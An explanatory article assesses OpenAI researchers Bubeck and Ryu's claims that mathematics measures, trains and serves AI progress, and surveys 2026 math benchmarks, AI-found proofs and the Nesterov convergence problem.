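# Is mathematics the road to AGI? The case made by OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck and Ernest Ryu

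## What did Bubeck and Ryu argue?

Mathematics is one of the main fields in which AI companies test their models. Large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT, learn to predict text. Early LLMs made mistakes in school arithmetic. By 2026 the best were settling mathematical questions that had been open for decades, and some of their developers were asking what this meant for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

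Two of those people, the OpenAI researchers Sébastien Bubeck and Ernest Ryu, set out their view in *What happens now that AI is good at math?* (2026), a 43-minute episode of OpenAI's podcast (episode 17, released on 28 April). They tell the host, Andrew Mayne, that mathematics has been an ideal gauge of AI progress. They also treat it as a training ground, where models may learn habits of reasoning that help elsewhere, and as a tool that scientists in other fields can already use through ChatGPT. Each of these claims could be true even if the others were false, and the speakers are much surer of some than of others.

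### The speakers

Bubeck has worked in mathematics for almost 20 years, mostly on the theory of machine learning and on optimization, the study of how to find the best option among many. He was an assistant professor at Princeton, then spent a decade at Microsoft Research and rose to vice president for AI at Microsoft, according to the Computer History Museum's short biography, *Sébastien Bubeck*. He became widely known in 2023 as lead author of "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a paper on early experiments with OpenAI's model GPT-4. In October 2024 he left for OpenAI to work towards AGI, according to a Microsoft statement in Fortune (2024). He argued the optimistic side in a public debate with the linguist Emily Bender, recorded in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025). Bender and her coauthors coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" for LLMs. By September 2026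 Bubeck was running OpenAI's mathematical research, according to Loupia's (2026) report on a dispute over credit for a proof, *OpenAI accusé d'avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme*.

Ryu earned a doctorate at Stanford in 2016, and UCLA's *Ernest Ryu* lists him as an assistant professor working on applied mathematics, deep learning and optimization. He joined OpenAI after he and ChatGPT settled a 42-year-old question about Nesterov's method, a well-known optimization algorithm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT as research partner in mathematical optimization* (2026) states that he works on the company's synthetic data team, which works with artificially generated training data, and that his main task is improving the model's mathematics.

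Both guests work for the company whose models they describe, and Mayne mentions in the episode that he worked on the release of GPT-4. No outside mathematician took part. A machine-made transcript of OpenAI's episode is available online, but it lacks speaker labels and contains several misspelt names, so quotations from it may differ from the recording by a word or two.

### Proofs and the models that write them

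A proof is a chain of statements, each following from earlier ones or from accepted assumptions, that ends with the statement to be proved. An open problem is a question for which nobody knows a proof, though the keeper of a list may also mark a problem as open because they missed an existing answer.

A good example is a problem that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Given $n$ points in the plane, how many pairs can be exactly distance 1 apart? Points spaced 1 apart in a row give $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about $2n$. The best arrangement known for decades, a rescaled grid, gives $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ pairs for some constant $C$. This grows only a little faster than $n$, because $C/\log\log n$ shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. In May 2026, three weeks after the episode, OpenAI (2026)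 announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture by showing that, for infinitely many $n$, there are arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that $\delta = 0.014$ works. A group of outside mathematicians checked the model's proof.

Computers can do some of this checking too. In the programming language Lean, a mathematician or a model can write out a proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step. If the check succeeds, the proof establishes the statement as written in Lean, but people still have to make sure that this formal statement is the question they meant to ask. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) raises this point about the hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. Complete Lean proofs came with 42% of the results,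 but a few days after the release nobody had yet compared the formal statements with the original problems.

The models that write such proofs are reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to produce a long chain of intermediate thinking before they answer. OpenAI's o1 was an early one. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, interviewed three of o1's developers about how it works through a problem, which includes backtracking, or giving up on an approach and returning to an earlier point. In its introduction, the firm concedes that o1 was better at mathematics than at writing essays, an early hint that the two skills need not improve together. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near the top, because it can no longer distinguish between them.

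### Mathematics as a gauge

About eleven minutes in, Mayne asks why any of this matters beyond the fun of watching a computer do mathematics. Bubeck's first reason is that mathematics makes it easier to measure how well a model performs. The questions are unambiguous and the answers can be checked, so everyone can agree on what was asked and whether the model got it right. By contrast, two competent judges may reasonably disagree about whether an essay is good.

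He soon qualifies the claim, saying that checking is easy only below research level and gets harder with new results. He also says mathematics "was just the perfect benchmark" for the last four years, but that models have now more or less saturated it. Later in the conversation he measures progress in what he calls AGI time, the length of human thinking that a model can match.

"Saturated" turned out to describe exam questions better than open problems. On 21 September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a model whose training began on 28 August had resolved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, on the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing open problems. The pace had surprised OpenAI's own mathematicians, which suggests that open problems are still a useful measure of new models.

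Bubeck and Ryu mostly use anecdotes to show how far models have come. Bubeck recalls his astonishment four years earlier that Minerva, a Google model, could take the coordinates of some points and give the line through them. Ryu says that as late as early 2025, models failed at two everyday tasks. One was working out how three friends could evenly split the cost of 17 items for a camping trip when each had paid for some of them, and the other was finding an hour for a video call between three people in Korea, Paris and California. In a harder test in 2023, he had asked ChatGPT to turn ordinary descriptions of planning problems, such as scheduling a baseball season, into exact mathematical form. It left out constraints and failed on schedules of realistic size. In 2025, with reasoning models, the same kind of problem became routine.

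About 18 months before the recording, Bubeck took part in a workshop debate on whether scaling LLMs (making them bigger and giving them more data and computing power) would help to resolve major open problems. Around 80% of the room said no at the start, but by the end the vote was roughly even. Eight months later, models were beginning to do research-level mathematics, which Bubeck counts as a clear defeat for the doubters. But a few minutes afterwards he says the debate was framed wrongly, because OpenAI does a great deal of research besides scaling and he cannot name a single cause for the jump in mid-2025. This somewhat weakens his first claim, because mathematicians who voted no on the ground that scale alone would fall short were not wrong if the progress came from scaling together with new research.

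### Mathematics as a training ground

The step from measuring progress to causing it takes Bubeck about a minute. Laid out in order, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Solving a mathematical problem takes long thought: days, weeks, sometimes years.
2. The thought must also stay consistent, because one mistake anywhere destroys the whole argument, however good the rest is.
3. A model that manages this must therefore be able to correct its own mistakes.
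4. An ability that a model acquires in this way will generalize to other domains.

The premise about fatal mistakes is a little too strong. Ryu says later in the episode that much published mathematics contains minor errors, and Leech and colleagues, who count 14 proofs in OpenAI's October release that needed repairs, call this normal at the frontier. A specialist can often close a gap in a proof. Still, an unrepaired error leaves the theorem unproved, while a market report can survive a weak paragraph, so a milder version of the premise is enough for Bubeck's argument.

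A correct proof is weaker evidence of self-correction, because someone or something other than the model may have removed the errors. By his own account, Ryu checked ChatGPT's work in the Nesterov case and told it when it had gone wrong. A model could also make many attempts and rely on an outside check to pick the good one. Either method yields correct mathematics without much of the self-discipline that Bubeck wants to see spread.

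The final step of the argument is that training on mathematics will make models better at other things, and Bubeck says only that "we are hoping" for this. He draws an analogy with schools, which teach mathematics to people who will never prove a theorem because it trains them to think logically, and he expects models to benefit in the same way. He offers no experiment in which training on mathematics improved a model at something else. The founders of Harmonic, another AI company, make a similar bet in Sequoia Capital's *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About to Change Math*. They observe that people who become very good at mathematics tend to be good at other quantitative work in science and engineering. That is true of many people, but it may only mean that the same people have a talent for both. Their bet is also narrower than Bubeck's, since it covers only quantitative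 fields.

When Mayne asks about biology and materials science, Bubeck gives a second reason to expect progress outside mathematics. He says OpenAI is not doing anything very special for mathematics. Its training techniques are general, the company applies them to everything, and he has "full expectation" that the same progress will come in all the sciences. Other accounts from the company are consistent with this. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the team behind OpenAI's gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for secondary-school students, says it used general-purpose reinforcement learning without formal verification tools. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and earns rewards for success. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture was also general-purpose. Ryu's job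 of improving the model's mathematics shows that some of the effort does go to mathematics in particular, though a company can use general techniques and still prepare special material for them.

This argument is different from the one about proofs, but the episode mixes the two. If practice at proofs makes a model better at biology, a laboratory that neglected mathematics would fall behind in biology too. If instead one training method works in every field, biology could advance without help from mathematics, which would merely be where people first notice the method working. Bubeck comes close to this second reading when he says that more progress is visible in mathematics partly because progress there is so easy to see. The hedged hope belongs to the argument about proofs and the "full expectation" to the one about a general training method, so a listener who blends them will think OpenAI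 is confident that skill at proofs transfers to other fields.

### Mathematics as a tool

The claim about usefulness is mostly Ryu's. He says that anyone who uses advanced mathematics without inventing it, such as a physicist or chemist who works with differential equations, can now have ChatGPT do all the mathematics the work requires. He also says the models can handle any mathematical problem that 99% of the population would want to solve. He adds that users should check the results and run simulations, since the models make mistakes.

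The 99% figure is an impression, not the result of a survey or test, and it counts people rather than problems. Most people rarely need more than arithmetic and a little algebra, so a model could satisfy nearly all of them and still be of limited use to an engineer. The claim about physicists and chemists is bolder and more interesting. They often need help before the calculation, when someone has to turn a messy situation into equations without leaving out a constraint. ChatGPT failed Ryu's baseball test at this stage in 2023.

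Bubeck adds that AI lets scientists use more advanced mathematics than they learned, and lets mathematicians who cannot program run computer experiments through Codex, OpenAI's coding system. None of this depends on transfer. A model that is bad at chemistry could still solve a chemist's equations if the chemist knew which equations to ask about.

### "The road to AGI"

*OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, an article on the AI news site The Decoder, is the source of the phrase now associated with the episode. It summarizes most of the conversation fairly and presents the spread of reasoning skill as something the researchers want. But it goes further than Bubeck did by describing proofs as demanding exactly the kind of capability a generally intelligent system needs. Bubeck said only that this capability is what one wants from reasoning models. The article also reports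 that 80% of people at the workshop were doubtful, but omits that opinion there later became evenly split.

OpenAI's own show, like The Decoder, links mathematics to AGI. Mayne opens the episode by promising to discuss "why you need math to reach AGI", and OpenAI's show page titles the central chapter "Why math matters for AGI". Neither guest repeats Mayne's claim that math is needed. They say that mathematics has been a good measure and is useful, and that they hope its habits will spread. All of this could be true even if there were several other routes to AGI.

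Bubeck comes closest to making a claim about AGI when Mayne asks about the role of humans. He extends the trend of the last four years, in which models went from problems that take seconds to problems that take days, and concludes that in a year or two they could do "more or less everything that human researchers do". He wants people to stay in control and choose the problems. Elsewhere he admits that nobody knows exactly how to get models to work continuously for weeks or months, so his forecast assumes that researchers will work this out.

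Nobody in the episode defines AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, dates the charter to 2018 and notes that definitions of AGI vary. By the charter's standard, producing a correct proof falls far short of AGI. An AGI has to work with little supervision, whereas Bubeck compares the current way of working to a professor who sets a student a problem and discusses each attempt. It also has to outperform humans at most paid work, and very little paid work consists of questions that everyone understands in the same way and answers that everyone can check.

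## What makes mathematics a useful measure of AI progress, and what has it shown?

Bubeck's claim, in OpenAI's episode, that mathematics makes a good benchmark is based on questions whose answers are easy to check. One example is how small the largest of four different positive whole numbers can be if no two groups of them have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, because their groups produce every total from 1 to 15 exactly once, but the smallest possible maximum is 7, from the set 3, 5, 6, 7. A marker needs no mathematics to see whether a model answered 7, and a program could mark thousands of such answers in a second.

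The problem extends from four numbers to $n$ numbers, the largest of which is $N$. Powers of 2 give $N = 2^{n-1}$, which is half of $2^n$. In 1931, when he was 18, Erdős asked whether $N$ must always be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$, however large $n$ gets. A model that guesses yes or no has an even chance of being right, so it earns credit only for a proof, and somebody has to follow every step of it. Mathematicians had found sets with $N$ as low as about $0.22 \cdot 2^n$ and had proved that $N$ cannot fall below a constant times $2^n/\sqrt{n}$, but they could not close the gap between these bounds. In 2026 GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, showed that the answer is no, because for any fraction $\varepsilon$, however small, there are sets with $N \le \varepsilon 2^n$. The model wrote its proof in Lean, as *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) explains.

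A numerical answer such as 7 is easy to mark, but it is weak evidence of reasoning because the model may have guessed, or the training data may have included the question and answer. A new proof is much stronger evidence, but it takes much more work to mark.

### Grading without an answer key

Bubeck concedes that checking gets harder at research level. The questions can also become less clear. Erdős problem 741 uses the word "density", which has several technical meanings. One proof-search system disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and it is still open under a third. Bloom's website of Erdős problems marks 741 as solved, but whether it is depends on which density Erdős meant. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours it takes to paint the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share a colour. The answer is thought to be 5, 6 or 7. Adamczewski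 and Bloom had to turn the problem into three separate conjectures to fit it into a test where a model must prove or disprove a statement.

The bigger difficulty is that an open problem comes with no answer to compare against. Some designers get around this by choosing problems whose solution is a concrete object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but easy for a computer to test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has a benchmark of this kind called FrontierMath: Open Problems. Adamczewski, who works at Epoch, and Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, point out that most research questions ask for a proof of a general statement, so there is no object to test. The test programs can also be wrong. In July 2026 Epoch removed two problems because its programs would not reliably have recognised a correct solution. Epoch also estimates that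 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required form, so nobody knows the highest achievable score.

Human referees can handle a wider range of problems. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians started First Proof by publishing ten lemmas (intermediate results) from their own research, whose proofs they had never released. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that experts accepted about five of the solutions from an internal OpenAI model. Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia had six solutions accepted by a majority of its assessors. For the second round the organisers ran four AI systems themselves and recruited thirty referees, who reviewed 39 submissions without knowing whose they were. Seven of the ten problems had at least one submission that passed. The referees also considered novelty, clarity and the accuracy of citations, and could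 send a flawed proof back for revision. This is a fair way to judge research, but the result is more like a journal's decision than a score, and every new model requires another round of refereeing.

Adamczewski and Bloom chose Lean instead. A model has to prove a conjecture or its negation, and a checking program accepts only a proof of exactly the statement they wrote down. This makes marking as mechanical as checking a numerical answer such as 7. But a model may find a correct argument and fail to translate it into Lean, often because Lean's shared library, Mathlib, lacks a standard theorem that the argument uses. They warn that their scores may therefore substantially understate mathematical ability. The check also doesn't show whether an accepted proof contains a new idea or repackages old ones, which can take experts a long time to decide.

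### From word problems to Olympiad gold

The early record is easier to interpret because the problems had known answers. In 2022, Google's Minerva impressed Bubeck by finding the line through some given points. Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's Olympiad entry, told Sequoia Capital that developers were still reporting scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, in 2024. They moved on quickly to MATH, a collection of competition questions, then to the AIME, an American invitational exam on which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and then to the USAMO, the American national olympiad, which asks for proofs.

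Ryu recalls models still failing his puzzles about the camping bill and the video call in early 2025, when developers had already begun to move away from grade-school tests. The date is approximate because he does not name the model versions. The puzzles are no harder mathematically than the word problems in those tests, but they require keeping track of more items, a skill that a short exam question does not measure.

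The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems worth seven points each. Google DeepMind's systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached silver-medal level in July 2024. A year later, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. According to Liu, former Olympiad medallists marked these proofs, not the Olympiad itself. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think earned the same score with official certification, so doubts about OpenAI's marking would not change the general finding that AI had reached gold-medal level. The Lean project's timeline also records a gold for Harmonic's system Aristotle, whose proofs a computer could check.

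In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their systems had scored 100% on that year's Olympiad, AFP reported. When several systems can get a perfect score on a contest, developers learn very little from it about which system is better. The Olympiad also never tested the ability to do research. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes Olympiad problems as puzzles with known answers, and Ryu makes the same point in the episode, adding that their solutions are short because contestants have only a few hours.

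### August to November 2026

Open problems then became the measure of progress. OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 and published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* on 1 August. The company chose problems on which the main result had not improved for at least ten years. One was to find the largest possible volume of a convex body whose centre of mass is the only whole-number grid point inside it, and the model found the answer in every dimension. The model also constructed a non-sofic group. Groups are structures that describe symmetry, and a group is sofic, roughly, if shuffles of finitely many objects can approximate it as closely as one likes. Until then, nobody knew whether every group was sofic.

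An internal version of Astra, then OpenAI's next major model, found the arguments. People turned them into manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated each one into Lean. OpenAI estimated that the computing needed to find all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000, or about $200 a problem. That is very cheap for problems of this standing, but OpenAI called the ten a selection and did not say how many problems the model had failed to solve. People may also have contributed more than this account suggests, since Liu notes that researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas came from their own unpublished work.

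The next result came on 8 September, when an internal OpenAI model proved that a smooth three-dimensional flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. Whether this can happen is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. Scientific American explains that when the equations "blow up", they give the fluid an infinite speed at some points, which is impossible in nature. In OpenAI's proof, an outside force acts on the fluid. Clay's official wording allows such a force in a proof of breakdown, but Liu stresses that the proof left the question without a force unanswered. The proof came from a large swarm of AI agents and includes about 230,000 lines of Lean.

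How much OpenAI's proof owes to other people is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They were building on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that Buckmaster posted about their progress hours before OpenAI's announcement. He alleged that OpenAI had tackled the proof after learning that he and Alpöge were using a specific method on a related problem. OpenAI denied this. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge, relying heavily on AI, published a proof of blow-up with no outside force.

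Of these announcements, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, dated 6 October, comes closest to a test with a known number of attempts. OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372 of them. By the company's figures, which Leech and colleagues analyse, 63% of these results are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. The full solutions number about 230, or roughly 6% of the problems given to the model. One of them extends a famous 1970 theorem about equations such as $y^2 = x^3 - 2$, which established that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The model proved the same for solutions in fractions.

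The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. The model tried almost eleven problems for each result OpenAI released, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the price per result was about eleven times higher. The human contribution seems to have been small. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta report that most of the results came from a single prompt. But OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders cannot check how much guidance the other prompts contained.

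The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers spread out. The zeros that matter lie in a strip of the complex plane where the real part runs from 0 to 1, and Riemann conjectured that all of them sit on the centre line, at 1/2. Because the question stayed the same while models improved, it gives an unusually clear series of readings:

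- In August, Claude tried to settle the hypothesis and could not, as Anthropic acknowledged. But the attempt produced a better bound on how many of the zeros must be on the line (and be simple, meaning that they do not coincide with one another). The proven share rose from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*.
- In October, OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry this clears an eighth of the strip on each side. Nobody had previously cleared more than a sliver that gets ever narrower. OpenAI states that this result did not come from its standard procedure, so it probably took far more than three hours of computing.
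- On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the whole hypothesis, which he had found with Claude.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), in which the maintainers of Lean and its library declared "full confidence" in the proof. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. There is no paper to read because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

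The human contribution here was substantial. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports Alpöge's account that he directed the search, beginning in an easier setting, and that Claude came up with a key idea near the end. The work took months of repeated attempts under expert guidance, whereas OpenAI used single prompts. The three readings therefore don't measure quite the same thing, since they come from two companies' models and the last one measures Claude together with a very good number theorist. Even so, going from a partial bound to a full proof of mathematics' best-known problem in three months is extraordinary progress.

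### The debate of December 2024

Very few mathematicians expected this, as the debate that Bubeck recalls in the episode shows. He does not name the event, but it appears to be his debate with Tom McCoy of Yale at the Simons Institute in Berkeley on 5 December 2024, since the date and subject fit. He recalls that opinion was about 80% against at the start and roughly 50–50 at the end.

The Simons Institute's *Debate* (2024) records the exact motion, which was that "Current LLM scaling methodology is sufficient to generate new proof techniques", specifically those "needed to resolve major open mathematical conjectures such as p!=np". The conjecture that P is not equal to NP, another Millennium Prize Problem, states that some problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly cannot be solved quickly.

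Much of what the motion describes has happened. None of the results above settles P versus NP, but that is only an example in the motion, and the Riemann hypothesis is at least as famous. It is harder to judge whether the proof techniques are new. Liu reports that many mathematicians think the unit distance result deserves a top journal because its method was so new. But the October paper on the zeta function introduces one new tool and mostly combines two existing methods. A strict judge might say that some of these results needed new combinations of techniques more than new techniques, though human mathematicians often work that way too.

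The motion remains unproven because of its opening words. The results of 2026 came from different methods than those current in December 2024, and nobody has tried to get them by giving the old methods only more data and computing power. Bubeck himself said that scaling alone was the wrong framing. Still, anyone who voted no because they thought language models would never produce such results was wrong.

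The room voted on whether scaling LLMs would be sufficient to resolve major open problems. In the episode, Bubeck remembers the question as whether scaling "will help us resolve major open problems", which is a much weaker claim. When he says the room was "so wrong in hindsight", he therefore makes the doubters look worse than they were.

### What the announcements leave out

Terence Tao of UCLA told Quanta Magazine that models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". He and three colleagues had reported both successes and failures when they tested AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, on 67 problems in 2025. It improved slightly on the best known answer for 23, matched it for 36, and fell short on 8. Readers can calculate a success rate from these numbers, but not from OpenAI's ten results of August.

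A success rate also depends on which problems it covers. OpenAI's rate in October was about 9%, counting partial results, while Leech and colleagues cite 45% from an earlier announcement by the same company. The gap more likely reflects different problems than a weaker model. Companies also choose when to announce results. Alpöge published the Riemann proof the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He conceded that the timing was terrible but denied a commercial motive, according to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026).

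FrontierMath Erdős tests models on problems chosen in advance. Bloom selected 68 conjectures from 652 open Erdős problems, picking those he considered hardest and most interesting. He required that a solution to any of them be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a human had found it. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing, 72 hours of working time, no human help and no internet access. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

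Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, many of them with larger budgets. These do not count towards the score, but they give an idea of how much luck and money matter:

| Erdős problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose groups all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Graphs that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
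| 126 | Prime factors of sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside graphs with many edges | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many edges a graph can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so those successes were not luck. Problem 1 was also solvable, but it took more than $300. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much as the benchmark run, and raised the number of solved conjectures from two to five. Spending more clearly brings more results, but they grow much more slowly than the spending. Another 172 completed attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures produced nothing.

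In a sense, this result does undercut the headlines, since models that can get full marks at the Olympiad mostly scored zero. But the 3% score here is not comparable to OpenAI's 6% rate of full solutions in October, because Bloom deliberately chose hard problems and accepted only Lean proofs, and the test did not include the internal model that OpenAI used in October. The low score is useful for measuring progress because it leaves plenty of room for later models to improve. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that, at $300 an attempt and a 3% success rate, a solution costs about $10,000, which they think may be a modest price for an important problem.

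Each of these tests measures a model together with the software around it. Liu, who helped to build several such systems, reports that GPT-6 Astra failed to find a new proof of a result in algebraic geometry called the Hartshorne conjecture, even with expert guidance. The same model found one in 20 hours without help when it ran inside Pharos, a system that organises many agents like a research group. Liu has an obvious interest in showing that such systems matter, and he presents selected cases. Still, if changing the software can turn a failure into a success, a model's score of zero may be partly due to its set-up.

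A single score also hides large differences between branches of mathematics. Jin and colleagues examined 32,944 mathematics papers posted online between March and 20 August 2026, and counted those whose authors disclosed a substantive contribution from AI, such as part of a proof. The share grew from 1.4% to 14.1% over these months. For the whole period, it was 13.1% in metric geometry and 11.7% in combinatorics, the mathematics of finite arrangements, but only 2.2% in the analysis of partial differential equations and 1.9% in numerical analysis.

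The figures show where mathematicians use AI and admit to it, which depends on habit and on who tries it first as well as on the models' ability. Jin and colleagues say that their data cannot separate these explanations, so the figures don't establish that models are strong at combinatorics and weak at differential equations. In fact, a model made one of its most famous breakthroughs on the Navier–Stokes equations, which are partial differential equations. Even so, the differences between fields mean that a benchmark made up entirely of Erdős problems, which are weighted heavily towards combinatorics and number theory, is a poor guide to how useful a model would be to someone in numerical analysis.

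The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a good answer to the suspicion that companies only show off problems that happen to suit AI. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), accepts that this was a reasonable worry about the earlier results. But for decades before the proof, people had named the Riemann hypothesis as the mathematical result that would signal dangerously advanced AI, so nobody picked it afterwards because a model had found it easy. Yudkowsky adds that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one around 2035. Human help remains a problem, however, since Alpöge guided Claude for months.

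All of these measures test models on questions somebody else has asked. Adamczewski and Bloom admit this about their own benchmark, and quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. In the episode, Bubeck says OpenAI's models have become so good at asking questions that people wonder whether to write papers about them. He gives no example, and none of the benchmarks above tests this ability.

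## How did Ryu and ChatGPT solve the Nesterov problem?

In October 2025 Ryu chose an optimization problem he had already failed to solve and gave it to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's February 2026 article about his work, he wanted a problem that had been open long enough for others to have tried it but looked simple enough to have a short proof. In *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method* (2025), Ryu and his UCLA colleague Uijeong Jang gave a short proof that Nesterov's method always settles on a single answer.

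### Nesterov's method

Minimising a function $f$ means finding the inputs that make its value as small as possible. If $f(x)$ is the height of the ground at the point $x$, the task is to reach the lowest ground. The question Ryu chose is about convex functions, whose landscape is a single bowl, possibly with a flat bottom, with no separate dips where an algorithm could get stuck. The function must also be smooth, meaning that its slope changes at no more than some fixed rate $L$.

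The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ points in the direction of steepest ascent. Gradient descent, which goes back to Cauchy in the nineteenth century, repeatedly steps the opposite way:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \frac{1}{L}\nabla f(x_k).$$

After $k$ steps, the height above the minimum is at most a constant divided by $k$, which mathematicians write as $O(1/k)$. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov found a faster method that adds momentum:

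$$x_{k+1} = y_k - \frac{1}{L}\nabla f(y_k), \qquad y_{k+1} = x_{k+1} + \beta_k\,(x_{k+1}-x_k).$$

The first formula is a gradient step from a look-ahead point $y_k$. The second formula finds the next look-ahead point by continuing some way in the direction of the last move. The multiplier $\beta_k$ is $(t_k-1)/t_{k+1}$, where the numbers $t_k$ start at 1 and grow. The standard choice $t_k = (k+2)/2$ makes the multiplier $k/(k+3)$. It rises from 0 to 1/4, 2/5, 1/2 and on towards 1, so late in a run the algorithm keeps nearly all of its momentum.

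After $k$ steps, Nesterov's method guarantees a height of $O(1/k^2)$ above the minimum. Ignoring constants, it needs about 100 steps to guarantee a height of 1/10,000, while gradient descent needs 10,000. *Understanding FISTA's weak convergence* (Bauschke and Moursi, 2026) points out that this order of speed is the best possible. FISTA is a widely used extension of Nesterov's method that can also handle functions with sharp corners and hard constraints.

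### Low values, wandering points

These guarantees are about the value $f(x_k)$, but the open question was about the points $x_k$ themselves. If $f(x, y) = x^2$, for example, the value does not depend on $y$, so every point on the line $x = 0$ is a minimiser. An algorithm that brings the value down to 0 has to bring $x$ to 0, but $y$ need not converge. The points $(1/k, \sin(\ln k))$ have values $1/k^2$, as good as Nesterov's guarantee, and the steps between them shrink towards zero. But the points never converge, because $y$ keeps drifting back and forth between $-1$ and $1$, more and more slowly.

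Nesterov's method would not drift like this on $x^2$, because the function has no slope in the $y$ direction and so $y$ keeps its starting value. But on a more complicated bowl with many minimisers, a bound on the function values cannot rule out that kind of drift.

Mathematicians already knew that the points produced by gradient descent converge to a single minimiser. Convergence is harder to establish with momentum, because the algorithm overshoots and swings back. Momentum can also change which minimiser the algorithm approaches. Bauschke and Moursi give an example in the plane where the minimisers form the line segment from $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 0)$. Starting from $(5, 0)$, the method without momentum ends at $(1, 0)$, whereas FISTA, which uses momentum, ends near $(0.483, 0.517)$, about halfway along the segment.

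The paper proves that for every smooth convex function with at least one minimiser, both $x_k$ and $y_k$ converge to the same minimiser. In OpenAI's episode, Ryu asks whether the algorithm could diverge in the worst case and adds, "The answer turned out to be yes." Taken literally, this means that he found a case where the method fails, but he presumably meant yes to convergence.

He also calls it a 42-year-old problem, but 42 years is the age of the algorithm. *The Iterates of Nesterov's Accelerated Algorithm Converge in The Critical Regimes* (Boţ, Fadili and Nguyen, 2025) credits the conjecture to Hedy Attouch and coauthors, who posed it about ten years earlier. By then specialists had proved convergence for versions of the method with slightly weaker momentum. For Nesterov's own version, they had proved it only in one dimension or under extra assumptions about $f$.

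### A ball with fading friction

Ryu and ChatGPT did not start with the algorithm. They started with a differential equation that approximates it, which Weijie Su, Stephen Boyd and Emmanuel Candès had introduced in 2014:

$$\ddot X(t) + \frac{3}{t}\dot X(t) + \nabla f(X(t)) = 0.$$

Here $X(t)$ is the position of a ball at time $t$, $\dot X$ is its velocity and $\ddot X$ is its acceleration. The slope pulls the ball downhill, and the middle term is friction (or damping), which fades over time. The number 3 comes from the multiplier in Nesterov's formula. Since $k/(k+3) = 1 - 3/(k+3)$, the algorithm loses about $3/k$ of its momentum at step $k$.

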